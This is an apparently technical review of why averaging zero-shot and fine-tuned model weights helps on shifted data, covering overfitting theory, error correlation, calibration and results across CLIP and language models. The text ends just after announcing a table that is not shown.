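*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses random fitting error in a linear regression with more weights than training examples. Pretraining finds the smallest weights that fit the pretraining data exactly. Fine-tuning then moves to the nearest weights that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, including the label noise. A second version, meant to represent early stopping, adds a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the pretrained weights, which keeps the model from fitting the fine-tuning data exactly.

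The correct weights for the two tasks have a common part but also differ randomly. Without a penalty, the average's error on the fine-tuning task is approximately

constant − 2αS + α²(S + V)

Here S is the mean squared change in the outputs due to the real difference between the tasks, and V is the variance due to label noise. The minimum is at α = S/(S + V), which is again D/(D + v).

Their main theorem has three parts, each of which holds with high probability:

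- A suitably small penalty makes the fine-tuned model better on the fine-tuning task, and even without a penalty it beats the pretrained model there.
- If the penalty is below a threshold λ′, every average between the best α and 1 beats the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task.
- Averaging can also lower the sum of the errors on the two tasks, for any α from half the best value up to 1.

The threshold is λ′ = σ²/(nζ), where σ² is the variance of the label noise, n the number of examples and ζ the variance of the difference between the tasks' correct weights.

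The theorem holds under fairly specific conditions. The pretraining inputs must vary in far more directions than there are examples, so that fitting noise there does almost no harm. The fine-tuning inputs must also vary in more directions than there are examples, but a comparable number, so that fitting noise there does real damage. The label noise and the difference between the tasks must be of similar size. The theorem therefore shows what follows when fine-tuning overfits, but doesn't show that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet meets these conditions.

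When λ = λ′, the formula gives a best α of exactly 1, so averaging can't improve performance on the fine-tuning task if the penalty is well chosen. In this theory, in-distribution accuracy that peaks partway along the path is a sign of too little regularisation. Wortsman and colleagues tried penalising the distance from the zero-shot weights, as well as other learning rates and numbers of epochs. None of these matched the best combinations of ImageNet and shifted accuracy from averaging. The comparison considers both accuracies together, so it isn't a clean test of the theory, but it suggests that averaging does more than remove random error.

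Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Fine-tuned, penalty on the size of the weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
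| The same, averaged with the pretrained model | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Fine-tuned, penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| The same, averaged with the pretrained model | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29. When Hao and colleagues repeated one of the averaged Llama runs with five seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the smallest improvements are uncertain on their own. They also found that MT-Bench scores fell with more training epochs, as we would expect from overfitting. MT-Bench tests the skill that models learn from Dolly, but its questions don't come from Dolly, so these scores are only a rough counterpart of in-distribution accuracy.

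Their second measure is how much general ability the model retains, rather than its accuracy on shifted data. They measure this with MMLU and Commonsense-QA, which test knowledge and common sense. For a given MT-Bench score, the averaged models generally retained more of this ability than the fine-tuned ones. The corresponding quantity in the theory is the error on the pretraining task, which is lowest at α = 0 because the theory makes the pretrained model's own error there negligible. Accuracy on shifted ImageNet pictures, in contrast, first rises as α increases from 0.

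### Learning rates and the course of fine-tuning

The effect of the learning rate suggests that random error isn't the only cause. The two ViT-B/16 models that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned at different rates were almost equally accurate on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on shifted data. If the rise above the straight line stayed the same, a difference of 8 points would move the shifted peak by about 0.14, while the ImageNet peak would hardly move.

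Over a wider range, from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, increasing the learning rate raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on shifted data by 8. Extra random error can't raise ImageNet accuracy, so the model must also have learned something systematic at the higher rate. We can't tell from these figures how much of the drop on shifted data comes from what the model learned and how much from added noise.

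In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested pretrained image classifiers after every epoch of fine-tuning. They measured effective robustness, a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy. Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

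Effective robustness can fall while both accuracies keep rising, so this decline isn't overfitting in the usual sense. Recht and colleagues found that a typical classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is about 1.11 times its ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 points. Relative to that baseline, end-to-end fine-tuning lowers the effective robustness of CLIP's ViT-L from 5.7 points to 1.3, and of its ViT-B/16 from 6.3 to 0.9, even though their accuracies on ImageNetV2 rise by 6.3 and 9.0 points. Effective robustness can therefore fall even if accuracy on shifted data peaks late.

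Andreassen and colleagues also tested whether staying accurate on the pretraining data preserves robustness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on CIFAR-10, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness was no higher than without them. So the retained ability that Hao and colleagues measured isn't a good substitute for accuracy on shifted data.

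Andreassen and colleagues found that the learning rate made little difference, in contrast to the CLIP results. But they tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a replication of CIFAR-10's test set, and used an older kind of network. If a higher learning rate mainly makes a model learn more of the dataset's conventions, we would expect it to reduce accuracy only slightly on a replication and much more on drawings or unusual photographs.

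Later results are mixed. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods across six training domains. Training only the last layer gave the lowest robustness to shifted data (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). The methods other than last-layer training differed little from one another. This is the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found on most of their datasets, so the choice of models and shifts matters.

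*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models lose some of their robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet but keep a significant part. It also cites an analysis that used the YFCC-15M dataset instead of ImageNet as the starting point, in which CLIP models were no more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore come from comparing it with models that have learned ImageNet's conventions.

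### ImageNetV2 as a test of shared conventions

Radford and colleagues raised a version of the conventions explanation in the original CLIP paper. Fitting a new last layer to ImageNet improved accuracy on ImageNetV2 but lowered it on four other shifted sets by 1.9 to 4.7 points. They suggested that the gains were "closely concentrated around the ImageNet distribution". They also varied the number of labelled pictures per category and found that effective robustness faded as the number grew. The conventions explanation fits this trend more easily, because more data should help a model learn conventions while reducing random fitting error.

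ImageNetV2 is a good test because Recht and colleagues deliberately copied ImageNet's conventions. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave annotators a task closely modelled on the original, with the same instruction to avoid drawings. They also matched selection frequency, the share of annotators who judge that a picture shows its category. If fine-tuning teaches conventions, it should help on ImageNetV2, and accuracy there should peak far from the zero-shot model.

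Both predictions hold. ImageNetV2 is the only one of the five shifted sets on which end-to-end fine-tuning improves both CLIP models, and its peaks are the farthest from the zero-shot model. Wortsman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.4 and 2.5 points on two replications of CIFAR-10's test set.

Still, only about two thirds of the ImageNet gain carries over to ImageNetV2 for either model. One possible reason is that ImageNetV2 doesn't replicate ImageNet exactly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching step let in pictures that were less clear than ImageNet's. Recht and colleagues had estimated each picture's selection frequency from about ten annotators. Flickr pictures are usually less clear than ImageNet's, so a high estimate was more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr picture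 than for an ImageNet one.

With 40 annotators per picture, Engstrom and colleagues measured average selection frequencies of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for this bias, the average drop in accuracy between the two sets shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6. The two datasets therefore differ in at least one convention, namely how clear a picture must be to be included.

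The endpoint gap also predicts the late peak on ImageNetV2, so the peak doesn't prove that conventions are the cause. Anything that makes fine-tuning helpful on ImageNetV2 will produce a late peak there. For example, the model may have become better at recognising objects in ordinary photographs, which would help less with sketches and toys.

An experiment to separate these explanations would have to change the conventions and measure how the gap responds. Researchers could photograph the same categories under two procedures, with different rules for framing and labelling, and make a training set and a test set from each. They would then fine-tune one copy of the zero-shot model on each training set and sweep α on both test sets. If conventions matter, each model should have a larger gap and a later peak on the test set that follows its own procedure. If fine-tuning mainly improves recognition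 of photographs in general, the training set's procedure should make little difference.

The two test sets would also need to be equally difficult. Recht and colleagues made three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of pictures, changing only how they used the selection frequencies. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest version and the hardest.

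## Errors the two models do not share, and confidence

Cues and overfitting are both faults of the fine-tuned model, but a third explanation involves the zero-shot model too. If the two models make different mistakes, averaging them can correct some of those mistakes and give higher accuracy than either model alone. The effect on the two peaks depends on how much of their error the models share.

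### The best weight when errors overlap

Let V₀ and V₁ be the mean squared errors of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' outputs, and let C be the mean product of their errors. If both errors average to zero, these are the two error variances and their covariance. The averaged output has the mean squared error

(1 − α)²V₀ + α²V₁ + 2α(1 − α)C

which is lowest at

α* = (V₀ − C)/(V₀ + V₁ − 2C)

The denominator is the disagreement D, so this is the earlier formula for α* in a different form. The new form separates the size of the errors from their overlap, which we can express as the correlation ρ = C/√(V₀V₁).

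Suppose the zero-shot model's error is V₀ = 4 on both datasets, while the fine-tuned model's error is 1 in distribution and 5 on shifted data. The last column gives D/4, the distance between the averaged model's error at α = 0.5 and the straight line.

| Dataset | Correlation | Best α | Error at the best α | Fall below the line at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
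| Shifted | 0 | 0.44 | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| In distribution | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shifted | 0.5 | 0.39 | 3.31 | 1.13 |

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging helps less and both peaks are further from the middle. The distance between them grows from 0.36 to 0.61. The benefit of averaging therefore comes from errors the models do not share, and these errors also pull both peaks towards 0.5 and closer together.

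The order of the peaks comes from the change in relative error. At a given correlation, the best α falls as V₁/V₀ rises, as long as the best α stays between 0 and 1. If the correlation and V₁/V₀ were the same on the two datasets, the peaks would coincide.

Correlation never moves a peak across 0.5, so a difference in correlation can reverse the order of the two peaks only if both are on the same side of 0.5. For example, if the fine-tuned model's error on another shifted dataset is 2 and the correlation there is 0.6, the best α is 0.88. That is higher than the in-distribution peak of 0.80 with uncorrelated errors, even though fine-tuning helps less on the shifted data. In the CLIP sweeps, mean accuracy on the shifted datasets peaks at 0.5 or below and ImageNet accuracy peaks well above 0.5, so a difference in correlation can't explain their order.

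The fine-tuned model is best on its own when C is at least V₁, or equivalently when ρ is at least √(V₁/V₀). In the two-feature example, fine-tuning finds the best weights for the fine-tuning data, and C and V₁ both equal 1/6. An in-distribution peak before α = 1 means C is smaller than V₁, so the fine-tuned model makes some errors that mixing in the zero-shot model would reduce. Random fitting error has this effect because it raises V₁ and leaves C unchanged. Cues and random fitting error both make the models' errors differ, so unshared error is not a full alternative to the first two explanations.

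### What independent errors would predict

Zhu and colleagues derive the best weight for independent errors to justify giving each picture its own weight. They write a model's probability for a category as the true probability plus a bias that is the same for all pictures and an error that depends on the picture. Their derivation rests on three assumptions:

- The bias is zero. They cite earlier work of their own on removing it from models like CLIP.
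- A model's avoidable error rate is proportional to the variance of the error that depends on the picture, with the same constant for both models. This relationship comes from a 1996 analysis by Tumer and Ghosh.
- The two models' errors are independent, so C = 0.

The fine-tuned model's best share is then E₀/(E₀ + E₁), where E₀ and E₁ are the avoidable error rates of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Zhu and colleagues describe this share as proportional to the ratio of the two models' accuracies, which is not strictly true. Fine-tuned and zero-shot accuracies of 90% and 60% have the same ratio as 60% and 40%, but if all errors are avoidable, the first pair gives a share of 0.8 and the second a share of 0.6.

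We can test the formula on whole test sets by treating all of each model's errors as avoidable. The ViT-B/16 model that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned end-to-end has an error rate of 18.7% on ImageNet and 46.2% averaged over the shifted test sets. The zero-shot model's error rates are 31.7% and 41.9%. The predicted peaks are 0.63 for ImageNet and 0.48 for the shifted average. The table repeats the calculation for their other CLIP sweeps.

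| Sweep | ImageNet peak, predicted | ImageNet peak, observed | Shifted peak, predicted | Shifted peak, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 0.63 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| ViT-L, end-to-end | 0.63 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L, last layer | 0.61 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The formula predicts the order of the peaks correctly in every sweep, but it puts them only 0.12 to 0.17 apart, while the observed distances are 0.3 or more. Positively correlated errors would explain much of this difference. With a correlation of 0.5 on both datasets, the predicted peaks for ViT-B/16 with end-to-end fine-tuning become 0.75 and 0.45.

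Independence fails most clearly for last-layer fine-tuning. The two kinds of fine-tuning have similar error rates on ImageNet, so their predicted peaks are almost the same, but the observed peaks are much later with last-layer fine-tuning. There the zero-shot and fine-tuned models have the same encoder, so we would expect them to share more of their errors. If we treat error rates as V₀ and V₁, the correlation that would put ViT-B/16's ImageNet peak where it was observed is about 0.4 for end-to-end fine-tuning and 0.7 for last-layer fine-tuning. These values are rough, because an error rate is not a mean squared error and the scale of the scores also affects the peaks.

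Accounting for correlation between the two models' errors can't fix the formula's predictions for the probability averages that Zhu and colleagues tested. Accuracy peaks at a mixing weight of 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on the mean of the shifted datasets. The formula predicts too high a weight in both cases, and a positive correlation would raise the ImageNet prediction further.

Zhu and colleagues discuss correlated errors in an appendix. They assumed independence because the zero-shot and fine-tuned models make diverse predictions, but they accept that this assumption can't hold in general, since the fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot model's weights. Adding a covariance term turns their best weight into the formula for α* above.

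They estimated this weight from the models' actual errors. After adjusting both models' confidence on validation data, they calculated each model's errors by subtracting the correct answer (1 for the true category and 0 for the rest) from its probabilities. They grouped the test pictures by their distance from training pictures that the fine-tuned model got right and the zero-shot model got wrong. The fine-tuned model's best weight fell with distance, as it had in the version with independent errors.

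Zhu and colleagues conclude that their weighting is also valid when errors are correlated. Their result supports the direction of the weighting but doesn't show that the correlation is small. If the correlation were the same at every distance, the best weight on the fine-tuned model would fall as its relative error rose, whether the correlation was 0 or 0.5.

### Which model is right, and which prevails

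The evidence for diverse predictions comes from Wortsman and colleagues, who compared zero-shot CLIP with versions of it with only the last layer fine-tuned. Their main measure, prediction diversity, is the share of pictures that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. If we score each answer as 0 when right and 1 when wrong, prediction diversity is the mean squared difference between the two models' scores, so it is the equivalent of D for right and wrong answers.

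The two models' accuracies constrain prediction diversity only loosely. For ViT-L on ImageNet, the accuracies allow a diversity from 8.6% to 38.2%. It would be about 31% if the two models made mistakes independently.

For comparison, Wortsman and colleagues trained two last layers on different random halves of ImageNet, since two trained on the same data would hardly differ. They also used three other measures to compare the models' predicted categories, probabilities and internal features. They concluded that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models are diverse both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. This helps explain why averaging raises accuracy on both, but not why accuracy on the shifted sets peaks closer to the zero-shot model.

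Wortsman and colleagues also examined which model prevails when the two disagree. They say a model overrides the other if the average with α = 0.5 gives that model's answer. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model overrides the zero-shot model more often than the reverse. The zero-shot model overrides the fine-tuned model more often on four of the five shifted sets, and the exception is again ImageNetV2.

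The same α therefore favours different models on different datasets. Wortsman and colleagues relate this to confidence, which they measure as the margin between a model's highest and second-highest scores. They use scores because the method averages them. The average margin is larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model under shift.

### How confidence changes the real weight

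Suppose the zero-shot model scores category A above category B by a margin m₀, the fine-tuned model scores B above A by m₁, and no other category comes close. The average of their scores favours A if (1 − α)m₀ is larger than αm₁, so the answer changes from A to B at

α = m₀/(m₀ + m₁)

The answer changes at α = 1/3 if the fine-tuned model's margin is twice the zero-shot model's, and at α = 2/3 if it is half as large. In both cases, the answer at α = 0.5 is that of the model with the larger margin.

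The difference in confidence between the two models should bring the two peaks closer together. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model is more accurate and more confident, so its effective weight is already larger than α, and a smaller α is enough to reach the best mixture. On most of the shifted sets, the zero-shot model is more accurate and more confident, so its effective weight is larger than 1 − α, and the best mixture has a larger α.

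Suppose the fine-tuned model's best real weights are the uncorrelated peaks from the first table, 0.80 in distribution and 0.44 on shifted data. Let s be the size of its scores relative to the zero-shot model's. If s is 1.5 in distribution and 0.75 on shifted data, the peaks move to 0.73 and 0.52 by the earlier formula for rescaled scores, and the distance between them falls from 0.36 to 0.21. If s were 4 in distribution and 0.8 on shifted data, both peaks would be at exactly 0.5.

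The measured differences in confidence can't cause the mismatch, because they reduce it. The peaks remain apart because confidence doesn't follow accuracy closely enough.

### Calibrated ensembles

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tested a way of averaging that relies on confidence to set the weights. (This is a separate paper from the one on distorted features.) They combine a standard model, which is usually more accurate in distribution, with a robust model, which is more accurate under shift. The method has two steps:

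1. Divide each model's scores by a constant, its temperature, so that its average confidence equals its accuracy on in-distribution validation data. Confidence here is the probability that a model gives its top category.
2. Convert the scores to probabilities and average the two models' probabilities with equal weights.

Neither step uses shifted data. Calibration (making confidence match accuracy) matters because an overconfident model can dominate the average.

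The accompanying theory assumes that the two models' scores are independent for pictures of the same category. If both models are also calibrated and all categories are equally common, then by Bayes' rule no way of combining their outputs has a lower in-distribution error rate than multiplying their probabilities, which amounts to adding their scores. The best α for averaged scores is therefore 0.5.

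Kumar and colleagues consider three ways in which the data can shift:

- A shift can weaken the evidence from both models by the same factor. Equal weights are then still best.
- The standard model's features can be missing. A model might recognise sloth bears by their shaggy manes, for instance, and then have to classify polar bears. In the theory, the standard model gives every category the same score, so the average repeats the robust model's answers.
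- A cue can reverse, so that it points to the wrong category. The average is then no better than the robust model and no worse than the standard one.

In the first two cases, α = 0.5 is best both in distribution and on shifted data, so the peaks need not occur at different values of α. When a cue reverses, giving the standard model any weight can only lower accuracy, so the best α is 0.

The peaks also fall at different values of α if the shift weakens the two models' evidence by different factors. Suppose the zero-shot model's scores stay calibrated after the shift, but the fine-tuned model's scores are twice as large as they should be. The best combination halves the fine-tuned scores, which is equivalent to α = 1/3.

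### Results on eleven shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on eleven natural shifts, with these average accuracies in percent.

| Model | In distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The ensemble matched or beat the better of the two models on ten of the eleven shifted sets and on eight of the nine in-distribution sets. On the other two sets, it was within about a point of the better model.

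The two models are zero-shot CLIP and a fine-tuned version of it for only three of the shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch). For the others, the robust model is a network with only its last layer trained, or one trained with a special method or without misleading inputs. The averages therefore show that the method works for many kinds of model pair, but they are less direct evidence about the WiSE-FT path.

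The method did less well on three datasets in which a cue reverses. The cue is the background in Waterbirds, and negation words or mentions of a Christian identity in the two text datasets. Accuracy on the worst-affected group averages 61% for the standard models and 83% for the robust models. The published averages imply about 75% for the ensemble, between the two, as the theory predicts.

Kumar and colleagues also measured confidence after calibration on in-distribution data. The table gives their figures for CLIP ViT-B/16, in percent.

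| Test set | Fine-tuned accuracy | Fine-tuned confidence | Zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 82.1 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 57.8 | 77.5 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 |

The more accurate model is also more confident on all four sets, which agrees with the margins that Wortsman and colleagues found. But the zero-shot model's lead in confidence is smaller than its lead in accuracy, at 16 points against 25 on ImageNet-R and 3 against 8 on ImageNet-Sketch. The fine-tuned model is overconfident on every shifted set, and more so than the zero-shot model. We expect this to leave the accuracy peak on shifted data closer to the zero-shot model than the ImageNet peak is.

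*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* also reports that the fine-tuned model is much more overconfident than the pretrained one. On images that only the pretrained model gets right, the fine-tuned model tends to be wrong by a large margin, so combining the two models is less likely to correct its mistakes. To discourage extreme confidence, the paper proposes fine-tuning with softened labels or blended images before averaging the weights. Simply scaling down the fine-tuned model also improved weight averaging significantly, though some of that gain could come from a change in the fine-tuned model's effective weight in the average.

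An ensemble can be more accurate than both of its models even when the more accurate model is less confident on average. On Landcover, a satellite dataset with Africa as the shifted region, the robust model was about 5 points more accurate than the standard model but 6 points less confident. The ensemble's accuracy was 60.8%, against 60.4% for the robust model and 55.7% for the standard model. Average confidence does not show how confident each model is on the pictures where they disagree, and only those pictures can make the ensemble better than both.

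### Calibration as a way of choosing α

Calibration can't remove the mismatch when we average scores. Let T₀ and T₁ be the temperatures of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. An equal average of their calibrated scores gives the same answers as an average of the original scores with α = T₀/(T₀ + T₁). Calibration therefore only selects a value of α and leaves the best accuracy on each dataset unchanged. This equivalence isn't exact when we average probabilities, but Kumar and colleagues found that averaging calibrated scores worked about as well as averaging calibrated probabilities on most of the datasets where they ran several trials.

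Calibrating the two models before averaging them seems to work better than choosing α to maximise in-distribution accuracy. Across all fourteen datasets, calibrated ensembles reached 74.7% on shifted data, compared with 72.1% when α was chosen by in-distribution accuracy. The two methods had about the same in-distribution accuracy. An equal average without calibration reached 73.1% on shifted data. Much of the benefit of calibration comes from a few datasets. On DomainNet, where the models learn from sketches and the shifted data are photographs, calibration raised accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%. On six others it added between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

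The mismatch also appears in this comparison's CLIP results, which use a fine-tuned model from outside the WiSE-FT paper. Choosing α to maximise ImageNet accuracy, instead of weighting the scores equally, raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7%. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 73.1% to 64.7% and on ImageNet-Sketch from 52.1% to 47.9%, but hardly changed it on ImageNetV2.

### Other measurements of shared errors

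A direct test would measure V₀, V₁ and C for a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version on ImageNet and each shifted set. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes the correlation between two models' errors on the same inputs from the correlation between the overall performance of two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Only the correlation between errors enters the formula for α*. Two models could have similar accuracy on every test set and still make quite different mistakes.

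*LE-GDA* (2026) measures shared errors in a different kind of model pair. It combines several classifiers built on features from one CLIP model, using a few labelled pictures per category. It measures overlap as the probability that two classifiers are both wrong, divided by what that probability would be if their errors were independent. Across 11 datasets and four CLIP models, lower overlap did not reliably predict a larger gain from combining classifiers (rank correlation 0.22, p = 0.17). This is a reason not to infer the size of the rise from a diversity measure alone.

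*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures errors in language models that judge other models' answers. Two judges fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The two judges therefore still shared much of their error. This is compatible with the near-independent seed effects in the CLIP experiments by Jang and colleagues, because those effects are only the part of the error that varies with the seed. Both judges were fine-tuned, so the result doesn't measure the correlation between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, but it gives further reason to doubt that models with a common starting point make independent errors.

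## Where the order of the peaks holds, weakens or fails

Most of the evidence so far comes from CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Other pretrained models, tasks and training methods have different endpoint gaps and amounts of disagreement, so results from them can show whether the same explanation holds. Fine-tuning also moves the weights by different distances in these settings, so the same α can put the interpolated model closer to or farther from the zero-shot weights.

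### How far fine-tuning travels

The mixing coefficient α is the fraction of the distance from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned model. At α = 0.5 the averaged model is halfway between them, wherever fine-tuning stopped. If fine-tuning had covered only a fraction k of the same line, each point on the line would have the same weights but its α would be divided by k, including the best α for shifted data and the best α for in-distribution data.

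The formula for α* gives the same result. When we average outputs, stopping at k changes the disagreement from D to k²D and the difference in loss from L₀ − L₁ to k(L₀ − L₁) + k(1 − k)D. Substituting these gives α*/k.

The table applies this to the earlier example with D = 0.20, where the best α for the full fine-tuning run is 0.75 in distribution and 0.40 on shifted data.

| Share of the distance, k | Best α, in distribution | Best α, shifted data | Fine-tuned loss, in distribution | Fine-tuned loss, shifted data |
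|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.60 | 0.278 | 0.373 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.370 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.440 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.278 | 0.513 |

In every row, the shifted-data peak is closer to the zero-shot model than the in-distribution peak. As fine-tuning goes further, both peaks move towards the zero-shot model and get closer together, so peak positions are not directly comparable between papers with different learning rates or training lengths.

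After a short fine-tuning run, accuracy can peak beyond α = 1. Reaching that peak requires extrapolating past the fine-tuned weights in the same direction. With k = 0.25, a sweep from 0 to 1 would put both peaks at 1 and hide the difference between them.

The rows for k = 0.5 and k = 1 have the same in-distribution loss, because the two values of k are equally far on either side of the in-distribution optimum, but their losses on shifted data differ by 0.07. This may partly explain why changing the learning rate affected CLIP's accuracy on shifted data much more than its ImageNet accuracy.

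Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a straight line, so stopping early isn't the same as averaging with the zero-shot model. Wortsman and colleagues found that models from various points during fine-tuning were worse than the best averaged models. The only other method that matched averaging with the zero-shot model was a running average of the weights during training, which also includes weights from earlier models.

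### Pretrained models other than CLIP

In the earlier sweeps, the shifted-data peak also varied with the endpoint gap in other pretrained models. It is near the middle of the path for ALIGN, later for the JFT-trained ViT-H and close to the zero-shot end for BASIC-L. In all three, ImageNet accuracy peaks later than shifted-data accuracy. If we take the middle of each observed range, the two peaks are about 0.4 apart for ALIGN, 0.3 for ViT-H and 0.5 for BASIC-L.

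The gap between the two peaks varies more in practical importance than in size. For ViT-H, Wortsman and colleagues report that α = 0.8 beats the fine-tuned model by 2.2 points in mean accuracy on the shifted datasets and stays within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet. Its mean on the shifted datasets is about half a point below the best that any α reaches, so a single α works well for both ImageNet and the shifted data.

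For BASIC-L, the zero-shot model beats the fine-tuned model by 7.8 points on the shifted mean. The equal average beats the fine-tuned model by more than 7 points on the shifted mean and by 0.4 points on ImageNet, so most of its improvement on the shifted mean only undoes the damage from fine-tuning. A parabola through the zero-shot model, the equal average and the fine-tuned model peaks only about half a point above the zero-shot model. Someone who cared only about these shifted sets would gain little from fine-tuning BASIC-L on ImageNet.

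### Weak zero-shot models

The zero-shot models in these examples already perform well on the task, but zero-shot CLIP starts below 30% on FMoW, a satellite-image task, and on iWildCam, which involves identifying animal species in photos from automatic cameras. The shifted test data for both come from different places.

Fine-tuning such a weak starting model greatly improves accuracy on both kinds of data, and the formula puts both peaks past the middle. Wortsman and colleagues found that the equal average beats the fine-tuned model on shifted data by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam, while losing at most 0.3 points in distribution.

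These comparisons are indirect evidence for the usual order. A parabola has the same height at α = 0.5 and α = 1 only if its peak is at 0.75. On FMoW, in-distribution accuracy is almost the same at 0.5 and 1, so its peak would be very close to 0.75. Shifted accuracy is clearly higher at 0.5 than at 1, so its peak would be at a smaller α. But FMoW is the task that the parabola fits badly, and curves of another shape with these values could peak in the opposite order. The comparison is better evidence that a poor zero-shot model can still improve a good fine-tuned one. Perhaps the zero-shot model's image features are better than its accuracy suggests, and the captions are the problem on satellite images.

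Having few training pictures adds a second complication because it increases random fitting error, which moves both peaks towards the zero-shot model. A weak zero-shot model moves them the other way. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) studied this combination in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuning on 1%, 10% or 20% of iWildCam's 129,809 training pictures and on 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 of Camelyon's roughly 302,000. In Camelyon, a model decides whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted images come from other hospitals.

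CLIP is a relatively weak starting point for both tasks. With few training images, DINO, a network of the same size trained on ImageNet images without labels, did better than CLIP both in distribution and on shifted data. Even so, weight averaging was the only method that significantly improved CLIP's robustness on iWildCam with both the full training set and the small ones. On Camelyon, the tested methods often helped with the full training set but failed with about 3,000 or 15,000 images, except for weight averaging with CLIP.

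Singh and colleagues set α = 0.5 by default, so this comparison doesn't show where the peaks are. They also measured improvement over a different network, MSN, rather than over the two ends of CLIP's own path. The results therefore support averaging as a method when the zero-shot model is weak, but provide little evidence about the order of the peaks.

MSN has no zero-shot classifier, so the two models averaged for this network were one with only a trained last layer and one fine-tuned end-to-end from there. Both had learned from the task's labels. On Camelyon, this kind of averaging did not improve robustness in at least one of the two smaller settings, possibly because the starting model had already picked up some of the training hospitals' peculiarities and so made fewer errors that the fine-tuned model didn't share.

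### Retained ability is a different measure

Many recent sweeps, especially of language models, compare accuracy on the fine-tuning task with accuracy on other tasks that the pretrained model could already do. Papers often call the second measure "out-of-distribution" accuracy too, although answering history questions, for example, isn't a shifted version of solving mathematics problems. There are good reasons to expect accuracy on other tasks to follow a different curve from accuracy on shifted data.

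Let e₀ be the pretrained model's error on the other task, and let δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to its output. If M is the mean product of e₀ and δ, the fine-tuned model's loss is L₀ + 2M + D, and the formula for the best mixing coefficient becomes

α* = −M/D

If the change is unrelated to the pretrained model's errors, M is zero and the best α is exactly 0. We expect something like this when fine-tuning on one task disturbs another at random. Hao and colleagues in effect make the same assumption in their theory.

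On a shifted version of the same task, the training labels contain information about the right answers, so fine-tuning should correct some of the pretrained model's errors. M is then negative and the peak lies above zero. An early peak in retained ability can therefore occur without cues, dataset conventions or overfitting. It shows that fine-tuning reduces performance on other tasks, but it isn't evidence for any of the explanations of the ImageNet result.

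### Language models after supervised and reinforcement learning

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce written solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. The researchers measured accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, and they measured retained ability as accuracy on seven other tasks, including general knowledge, common sense and following instructions.

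The table shows how each kind of training changed accuracy, in percentage points, for the four models in their main comparison.

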